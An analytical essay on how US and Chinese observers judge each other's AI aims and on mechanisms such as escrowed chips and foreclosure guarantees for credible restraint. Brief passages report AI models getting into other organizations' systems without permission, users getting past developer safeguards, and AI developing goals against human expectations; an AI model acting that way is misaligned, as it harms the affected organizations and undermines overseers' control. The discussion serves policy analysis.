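Matthew Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese Communist Party. His evidence in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) is mainly official statements and plans. He starts with a 2017 national plan that included research on "generalizable" intelligence. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI, and Anhui province was running its own three-year program. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the government set AI targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

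Johnson knows that most of these documents are about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. He argues that Beijing treats these uses and frontier research as parts of one strategy, because useful products bring in money and public support while research leads toward AGI. If he is right, China's enthusiasm for practical applications doesn't show that it is uninterested in AGI.

Johnson also finds artificial general intelligence (AGI) in texts that don't mention it. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He also cites a 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries. A general large model is something like the system behind a chatbot, and a government can want those in its factories without expecting a machine that matches people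 at most cognitive tasks. Johnson's best evidence is an action the government took in 2020, when the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for AGI research, although one institute is a small commitment for a country of China's size.

Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan (2026) thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will make many industries more productive. His evidence is mostly conduct, such as national programs to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and Chinese companies' efforts to make models cheap to run. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* reaches the same conclusion from China's stated strategy, which puts long-term development first, and contrasts that strategy with Silicon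 Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, so part of the dispute is about whose aims count as China's. In 2025 ChinaTalk published an essay in the form of a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but criticized the question for assuming that China has a single aim. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, had said "Our destination is AGI", while Baidu's head, Robin Li, had said that the most powerful AI was still far from it.

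A government can benefit from a company's success without sharing its aim. If DeepSeek built AGI next year, Beijing could take control of it even if no official had planned for AGI. An American official who wants to know when China might have AGI should therefore look at the companies' aims as well as the government's.

### One phrase in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the Chinese government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, in which it promised to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Analysts interpret this stated aim in two ways.

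China's aims are hard to read partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI". The Politburo used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, later explained that it meant systems able to do many tasks rather than just one. The industry ministry then listed it in a funding program alongside the Metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to have data centers with only 1,024 AI chips by 2025.

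Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that it is not safe to read "AGI" so modestly in 2026. The new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so its drafters presumably meant something more advanced. This separate listing supports Johnson's conclusion but weakens some of his evidence, because if Beijing distinguishes AGI from general large models, the industry ministry's instructions about those models were not instructions about AGI.

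On the other reading, the phrase commits the government to very little. Qian points out that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and cites the analyst Poe Zhao's view that Beijing's AI agenda for 2026 puts "concrete deployment targets" ahead of general ambitions. The plan uses much stronger language about chips. Chan notes that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all on semiconductors.

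Beijing's city government had already used the phrase in May 2023, when it promised to explore "new paths toward AGI." Its appearance in a national plan three years later fits Johnson's account of local experiments growing into national policy, but officials may also have been repeating a stock phrase.

Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that Beijing was planning a race to AGI. A government planning one might have an 80% chance of including such a phrase in its plan, compared with 50% for a government that only wanted to keep its options open. Reading the plan should then raise the analyst's estimate to about 29%, so the phrase is some evidence of a race but can't settle the dispute.

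Qian has better evidence about who influences China's leaders. The plan emphasizes software agents, robots, swarms of cooperating machines, and AI that works with images and sound, much as Chinese AI scientists already had when describing the path to AGI. One of those scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi. Even so, Qian considers Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is close and will transform the world.

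### Money, chips and robots

Chan's figures on spending suggest that China isn't racing. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

However, low spending may reflect a lack of money and chips rather than a lack of ambition. ChinaTalk's Believer says that Chinese companies would build huge clusters of chips if they could get enough of them. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centers that were often underused. This is a good reply because China chose to scatter the chips, even though US policy partly determined how many it had.

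The Skeptic's evidence is now dated. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger indicates that Huawei probably had more than 100,000 AI chips on one campus by November 2026. ChinaTalk had said it might change its view if the government or major investors radically concentrated resources while changing their public tone. The campus is a step in that direction, but it doesn't meet the test, since Huawei could be renting the chips to thousands of customers instead of using them to train one enormous model.

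Washington allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under license. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably want every good chip it could get, even from a supplier it didn't trust. One that expected a contest of ten or twenty years might accept weaker chips now to become independent later. The small orders are therefore more consistent with preparing for a long contest than with rushing to build AGI.

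China's spending on chip factories is weaker evidence that it is pursuing AGI. Chan calls the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors "Manhattan Project-like", after the crash program that built the first atomic bombs. But China would want its own chips for phones, cars and weapons even if it had no interest in AGI.

Chan treats China's interest in robots as a sign that it is running a different race from the American one. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. But Qian reports that many Chinese scientists regard such work as a route to AGI. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, describes a loop in which an AI "brain" gets hands and feet, acts in the world and learns from the results. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, makes the related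 argument that an AI trained only on existing data can't go far beyond what people have already expressed.

Chan therefore sees a robot laboratory as a substitute for AGI research, while Zhang sees the same laboratory as part of that research. To interpret the laboratory's work, an analyst has to know what its funders believe. Qian thinks that the state probably wants robots because China's workforce is shrinking, and that scientists present their own hopes for AGI in terms that will persuade officials to fund them. Qian also suspects that each country's theory of AGI suits its circumstances. American companies have plenty of chips and expect software to be decisive, while China has few chips and many factories.

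### Words that Chinese laboratories have no reason to use

American developers talk openly about recursive self-improvement, meaning automated AI research that needs little or no human help. Western analysts look for the same talk in China and take its absence as a sign that Chinese laboratories aren't attempting it. Qian argues that this is a mistake, since a laboratory can automate its research because that is useful, without believing any theory about AGI.

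Qian gives two examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the recordings directly back into training. The institute also reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, although other Chinese companies saw MiniMax as a commercial business with no interest in AGI. Neither organization used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, and the institute wrote instead about "agentic" abilities and the government's targets for spreading AI through the economy.

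A hypothetical example shows how little an analyst can learn from a Chinese laboratory not using the American term for automated research. Suppose that 20% of Chinese laboratories doing this work would use the term, as would 5% of those not doing it. An analyst who initially saw a 50% chance that a laboratory was doing the work should lower that estimate only to about 46% on finding that it never used the term.

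Chinese developers other than MiniMax have since begun to talk about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by jacquesthibs, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". An analyst who waited for these statements would have noticed MiniMax's work nine months late.

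Qian advises watching for real signs of capability instead. This would detect progress at a laboratory that says nothing about its ambitions, but Qian's own examples are also statements by the laboratories, though more technical ones, and automated research is among the hardest capabilities to measure from outside. Even an analyst who followed the advice perfectly would learn only what Chinese laboratories can do, not what Beijing plans to do with it. Qian's argument removes a bad reason for thinking that China isn't racing, but gives little reason to think that its government is.

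### What Washington infers from free models

In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party call the release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese AI.

The committees infer China's aims from both official statements and companies' conduct. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have described a policy of "low-cost technology exports" combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreigners adopt a cheap product and then find it hard to stop using it. Leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money but are supported by state funds, state shareholders and subsidized computing power. They charge prices that American companies struggle to match, and some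 new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace such equipment.

A company could do most of this without any direction from Beijing. Chan points out that free models attract developers who care about cost, and that Meta's Llama models were once the standard in this field. Companies in second place commonly give a product away to win customers and charge for it later. State support is better evidence of a national strategy, but China subsidizes many industries, and it would have reasons to support AI companies even if they sold only to Chinese customers.

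Open weights are also a poor way to make customers dependent, because a customer who has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer raises its prices or stops releasing new versions. The committees answer that companies build models deep into their products and may need months to replace them. Switching would be expensive, but an American company that keeps a working copy has much more time to do it than one whose supplier can turn off the service.

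In the committees' account, open models make foreigners dependent on China, and the limits on foreign access that Beijing has reportedly considered would exploit that dependence, so either policy seems to confirm the theory. Timing could help test it. A government that wanted dependence would wait to restrict access until foreigners relied heavily on its models, whereas one that feared losing its secrets or arming its rivals might restrict access earlier.

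The committees and Bessent also cite cyberattacks carried out with Chinese models. In the committees' example, an attacker breached South Korean banks using an open-source Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack shows what a freely available model can do, but it is hardly evidence of Beijing's intentions, because anyone could have downloaded the same software.

In the 2026 edition of their yearly threat assessment, US intelligence agencies call China the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI and say that it aims to overtake the United States and become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026). They cite China's talent, data, government support and widespread use of AI. The article calls the assessment "hysterical", so its writer had a strong incentive to pick the most alarming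 parts.

The aim that the agencies attribute to China closely resembles the goal its State Council announced in 2017, to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The agencies may also have secret evidence for the aim, but an analyst could have reached the same judgment from China's public statements alone, and used capability only to show that China might succeed. Wanting to be the most influential AI power also doesn't imply a race to AGI. China could become more influential by supplying cheap models to a hundred countries while remaining several months behind the American frontier.

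### What Chinese observers make of American aims

Chinese commentators have less need to guess at American ambitions, because American officials and executives announce them. Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI. The day after the November summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI first. The commission can't spend money or give orders, but a Chinese reader could easily take its recommendation for government policy. An American could make the same mistake by treating a paper from a Chinese state academy as Beijing's plan.

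China has publicly rejected the idea of a race. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as evidence of restraint. The Believer calls it diplomatic rhetoric meant to keep Americans from panicking. China would gain from calming Washington whether it was racing or being patient, so we can't tell from the remark which of them is right.

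Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua University's Institute of AI International Governance, gives more weight to conduct. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao contrasts a vision of AI as a strategic asset, which governments protect with export controls and alliances, with a vision of AI as a global public good. Xiao associates the second vision with China, citing its plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization and its offer of 5,000 training places to developing countries.

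Export controls are fairly good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead, since they deprive American companies of sales. They are weaker evidence of what it wants to do with its lead, because a government that hoped to dominate China and one that feared a Chinese attack would both restrict chips. This ambiguity is typical of the security dilemma. Xiao also reads Beijing's aims generously. Free models and training places can both spread the benefits of AI and extend Chinese influence, so Xiao and the House committees may each be partly right about the policy.

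*People's Daily Online* takes a more cynical view of American motives, arguing that Americans inflate the Chinese threat to win looser regulation and tighter export controls that benefit their own companies. Its main example is a group called Build American AI, which paid for social media videos promoting American AI and warning about China. Influencers received about $5,000 for each TikTok video. The group has links to a political fund that received money from the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and other technology investors. The article describes the campaign as a grassroots extension of the official American narrative.

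That last step treats private companies as an arm of the American government. The House committees make a similar claim about China, writing that its developers "increasingly" answer to Beijing. Their case is stronger, since the Party has far more power over Chinese companies than the White House has over American ones. But observers on both sides tend to see one coordinated plan where there may be many people pursuing money, influence or scientific fame. That mistake makes a rival look more purposeful than it is, and therefore more threatening.

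The *People's Daily Online* article is in English, so it mainly shows what Beijing wants foreigners to think. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is a better guide to what officials tell one another. In November 2026 it published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though the essay did not call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some may read the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

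Readers worried about AI safety may find the essay encouraging, but it also weakens the claim that Beijing sees AI as just another industrial technology. As ChinaTalk's Believer argued, people who don't believe in transformative AI have no reason to fear that it will destroy them. If Chinese leaders share the essay's fears, they probably also think AI could become powerful enough to be worth racing for.

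### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give great weight to such meetings, so it matters what each man learned from them about the other's aims in AI.

The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

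Bessent said before the November summit that the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails".

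The two governments describe the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called for coordination against security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also seem to use different terms. The White House had announced in September that both would say "super intelligence", but in Xinhua's account only Trump uses the phrase, while Xi refers to "artificial intelligence".

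Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would let an AI system choose targets by itself once a person had started the operation. Since the American treasury secretary's own descriptions differ, Chinese officials may well understand the agreement differently from either of them.

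*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging at their meeting, and Trump speaking of a "very special relationship". Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A Chinese analyst could conclude from the leaders' warmth that Washington wanted to cooperate, or from the chip restrictions that it wanted to hold China back. Both conclusions could be correct, since Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the competition.

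These contacts give each president some reason to think the other would rather avoid an accident. The public accounts contain almost nothing about what either government would do with a large lead in AI, which is what the other most needs to know. Either president might have discussed this in private, but he would have had strong reason to make his government's plans sound harmless.

### How the readings differ

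| Observer | Reading of the rival's aims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | AGI is central to Beijing's strategy | Words |
| The Wire China | Beijing puts long-term development first | Words |
| Chan | Beijing wants useful AI across the economy, not AGI | Conduct |
| ChinaTalk | There was little sign of a government race in early 2025 | Words and conduct |
| Qian | Beijing is curious about AGI, and laboratories may automate research without saying so | Words, with advice to track capability |
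| US intelligence agencies | China wants to be the most influential AI power by 2030 | Possibly words for the aim, capability for the danger |
| House committees | China wants foreign dependence on its models | Words and conduct |
| Xiao Qian | The United States treats AI as a strategic asset | Conduct |
| People's Daily Online | Americans exaggerate the threat to help their own companies | Words and conduct |
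| Trump and Xi | The other side will cooperate to keep AI under human control | Personal contact |

None of these observers infers a rival's aims from capability alone, although Mearsheimer recommends judging by capability and intelligence agencies did so in Yarhi-Milo's cases. One reason may be that most of these observers work outside government, where five-year plans are free to read but few people can photograph a data center from space or intercept a minister's telephone calls.

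Analysts who rely on words also disagree with one another at least as much as with those who rely on conduct. Johnson and The Wire China both examine Chinese strategy and reach opposite conclusions. Chinese leaders and officials produce so many documents about AI that analysts can find support for nearly any view, unless they decide in advance which documents count.

### What the secret assessments may contain

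Published commentary can't show what either government concludes in secret. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so readers can't check how closely the secret evidence supports the public claims. The committees' evidence may be stronger or weaker than it appears.

The public version of an intelligence judgment can differ a good deal from the classified one. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified estimate, so the public saw more agreement than existed. American agencies may be similarly divided about Chinese aims in AI. Some analysts may think Beijing is preparing a secret race while others agree with Chan, and a single sentence about 2030 would not show that disagreement.

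Even less is public about Chinese intelligence. Beijing publishes no equivalent of the American threat assessment, and articles in the state press may reflect what Chinese leaders believe, what they want Americans to believe, or what an editor thought those leaders wanted to read. Chinese agencies may also have stolen documents from American companies that would make public speeches irrelevant to their assessments.

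Leaders may also ignore their intelligence agencies, as Reagan did, though historians could establish this about Reagan only after the archives opened. If Trump has decided from his meetings with Xi what Xi wants from AI, the records showing how he did so may stay closed for decades.

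## Whether promises of restraint in AI can be made credible

Chinese leaders can't learn from a friendly summit what Washington would do with a large lead in AI, so they would have to decide whether to believe an American promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest examine what would make such a promise believable. They propose a strategy of *restraint*, in which the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if powerful AI made that easy. Adversaries fear such a threat, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". The United States would make the promise out of self-interest, because a preventive war with a frightened adversary would do it severe harm even if it won.

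American companies build the models, but the armed forces would presumably be the ones to use them against other countries, so most of the proposals concern the government. Foreign observers may not distinguish between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise from Washington would therefore probably have to cover the companies' models too.

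### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals into four kinds, according to when a state bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, applied the four kinds to AI and is the source of the examples in this table.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example |
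|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining tools that account for the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the money | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

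These examples may show that a government is careful with AI, but they show little about whether it would attack anyone. A state planning a conquest would also want well-tested models that its officers could understand. The penalty or refund can reassure a rival only if it depends on whether the state leaves that rival alone.

Patell and Guest analyze each kind of cost with a simple game. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States and China 100 each. If China does not attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive American government would then gain 1,000 by trampling China, while a restrained one would gain nothing from it.

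Sunk costs can't show China which of the two governments it faces. The restrained one would give up as much as 100 to convince China not to attack, because it would lose that much in a war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 1,100, because it would avoid the war and also be free to gain 1,000 later. It can therefore match any sacrifice the restrained government is willing to make. Installment costs fail for the same reason. In Kydd's model, benign states could show that they were benign because hostile ones were eager to exploit a rival immediately, but here an aggressive state does better by waiting.

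Tying hands can work if a government would lose at least 1,000 by breaking its promise. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so China wouldn't need to know which kind it faced, and it still wouldn't know. A refundable deposit of 1,000 has the same effect if the United States loses it by attacking.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they thought the country had gained from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country that dominated the world would need their cooperation much less. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since a country may find ruling as a tyrant less attractive than being rich and admired, but they doubt it would be enough.

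Their game includes only governments that gain nothing from trampling and governments that gain enormously, which makes it harsher than real politics in one respect. A government that would gain only 50 by breaking its promise would keep it if it would also lose 50 by breaking it. Ordinary political consequences might therefore restrain the opportunistic states in Yarhi-Milo's classification, but they would not stop a determined conqueror.

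### Changes in power and in aims

Patell and Guest argue that a large lead in AI would worsen what they call the *power shift problem*. A penalty that restrains a state today may be trivial after AI has made the state much stronger. If the gain from breaking a promise rises from 1,000 to 10,000, a penalty of 1,000 no longer deters the state. Similarly, if a state deposits a tenth of its yearly output as a guarantee and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only a hundredth of its output. The state's past behavior also becomes a poorer guide to its future behavior, because other powers were constraining it at the time.

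The other obstacle is the *type shift problem*. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. In the formal version, an adversary that trusts today's government will still attack if the chance of such a change exceeds its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being trampled. If China would lose 100 in the war and 1,000 by being trampled, the limit is 10%. If a restrained American government has a 2% chance of turning aggressive each year, the total chance is 9.6% after five years and 11.4% after six, so China could tolerate the United States being five years from a decisive advantage but not six.

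Patell and Guest present a change of leaders as a way for a tied-hands promise to fail, but their own game suggests that this depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough to deter an aggressive government, the promise holds even if a restrained government becomes aggressive. A change of leaders is dangerous if the penalty was already too small, or if the new leaders want domination even more than the negotiators allowed for. Evidence about a government's character is much less durable, since the next election can make it worthless.

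A temporary promise may also be enough. If Chinese leaders expected to catch up within three years, they would need it to hold only until then.

### Measures that need no new technology

The United States could start with the rules that companies give their models. A *model specification* describes how a developer wants an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty. The government could also adopt public procedures for changing the rule and let very few people use a model without it. These steps would make it harder to use the model to attack another country, though probably not by much.

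Congress could demand a say before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so it could fall outside that definition. Covert action is even harder to control, because the president can delay telling most members of the intelligence committees about an operation, possibly indefinitely.

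The Defense Department could also relax the secrecy around weapons developed with AI. The secretary can limit some details of the most secret programs to a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. But new rules for AI weapons could make a rival think that such weapons were about to appear, and so increase the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these measures would be enough, but think several together might be. That depends partly on who controls them. If one president can rewrite the model rules, replace the cautious generals and ignore the consultation requirement, an adversary has little reason to count them as three separate safeguards.

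### Deposits and automatic penalties

A larger penalty would probably require the United States to give up control of something valuable. In an *escrow*, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. But the United States could behave well until it got the asset back and then attack. To avoid having to return the asset, Patell and Guest suggest putting a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

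AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones for the deposit to matter. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artifacts, which AI would not make more plentiful, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

The strongest objection to escrow is that a country powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals may also be powerful enough to take back the chips it deposited. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on another country. A depositor such as the United States would then have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time to recover them.

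A machine could also impose the penalty, such as a switch that cut the power to crucial American military data centers when sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result, so the penalty still relied on governments to enforce it. A switch would not need governments to enforce the penalty, but an enemy who fed it false evidence could disable American forces during a crisis.

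### Removing the option to attack

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or systems that refused to use those abilities even on the American government's orders. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would not need to judge American intentions or worry about a change of leaders or a growing American lead.

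Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

Even a model that always refused prohibited requests would not satisfy a suspicious rival. The rival would have to check that nobody had retrained the model, and retraining is cheap for anyone with a copy of its parameters. The rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret models, which might mean tracking most of the advanced chips in the country. Patell and Guest point out that American companies would have good reason to resist inspections that could teach foreigners how to build better AI.

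The guarantee would also have to cover whatever the model invented. A model could refuse to attack anyone and still help discover a technology that soldiers later used for an attack. Preventing this might mean forbidding much useful science.

A similar problem arises when AI systems help build their successors. A model that refused to take part in an attack might still help engineers build one that didn't refuse. Developers could try to make each generation of models pass the refusal on to the next. But they might then be unable to correct a model that had learned the wrong goals, and a malicious government could use the same method to make its own rules permanent.

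*Active shields* apply the idea to weapons by building in limits that prevent offensive use. A missile might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, though, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. A limit based on location is simpler, because the missile only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate either, so a government that relies on nuclear deterrence is unlikely to accept it.

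Patell and Guest say that these mechanisms are speculative and that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today. They are more hopeful about modest measures if the adversary is unsure what American AI can do and what the United States intends.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Promises to limit AI are hard to verify by inspection. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are very similar and closely intertwined. A government can easily pass off military AI as civilian, and an inspector who looked closely enough to detect this would learn many other secrets.

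Nuclear inspections reveal far less than AI inspections would. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can tolerate the visit. An inspector of a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

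One proposal is to regulate the weapons that contain AI and leave the general technology alone. Its proponents want military systems to be easy to recognize, and they think governments can deliberately make them so. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart, though neither government had made the change for that purpose.

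Unless states act to prevent it, AI will probably make weapons harder to recognize. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a navy could fit missile launchers to an automated cargo ship that looked like any other cargo ship.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to stop this. Members would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips or separate networks, and accept regular audits. They would sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to keep their customers. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

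The main objection is that a watermark identifies only the weapons their owners choose to mark. A government planning a surprise could put an unmarked civilian model in a weapon, and the missing watermark would look like evidence that the system was harmless. Vaynman and Volpe would answer that audits make cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. But an army can copy a model in minutes, which is easier to hide than the buildings and centrifuges Iran had to conceal.

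They acknowledge that a cartel can survive only if cheating brings a small, brief advantage, and that it would fail if the first country to reach AGI could eliminate its rivals. Their plan therefore suits a world in which the United States and China stay fairly close in AI capability. If one country pulled far ahead, as Patell and Guest worry could happen, the temptation to cheat would be much greater.

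Identifying a system as military also doesn't reveal what it is for. If China could count every American weapon that used AI, it would know more about American capabilities, but it would still have to judge whether the weapons were meant to defend Taiwan or to attack China.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system.

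The companies have to hire the auditors by December 31. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Accord is a costly signal in several ways. By signing in public, the companies have made it a little harder to back out, and they will pay for new staff now and audits later. But an aggressive government would want all this too, because a model that escapes its developers' control is a poor weapon. China can therefore learn almost nothing from the signatures about what Washington would do with a large lead.

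The Accord doesn't rule out an attack on another country. The companies promise to stop their models from hacking systems in "unintended ways", so if the American government ordered a cyberattack on China and a model carried it out correctly, the hacking would be intended and wouldn't break the Accord.

A company that ignored the Accord would break no law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. The company would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, which could be expensive for a business that wants government contracts. Breaking the pledges might also encourage Congress to turn them into law, an option the signatories left open. The government would face none of these consequences if it misused the models itself.

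Chinese readers already know how weak the commitments are. CFi.CN's short news item *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) lists the deadlines and says that many of the pledges are voluntary.

Beijing could easily learn whether OpenAI had hired an auditor, but probably not what the auditor found, because the reports go to a committee of the company's board. The Chinese government might hear of a serious failure through a leak or a voluntary disclosure. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission. If companies published their audits, foreign governments would learn more about the risk of accidents, but also about weaknesses they could exploit.

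### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate an agreement between governments, called the Manchester Compact, in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

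No government has joined the Compact yet, so none can break it. The United States may refuse to join. In February the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke in favor of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). If the United States and China both signed, one likely reason would be that the final text demanded very little. All G20 members, including China and Russia, have already endorsed nonbinding, American-backed principles for light regulation.

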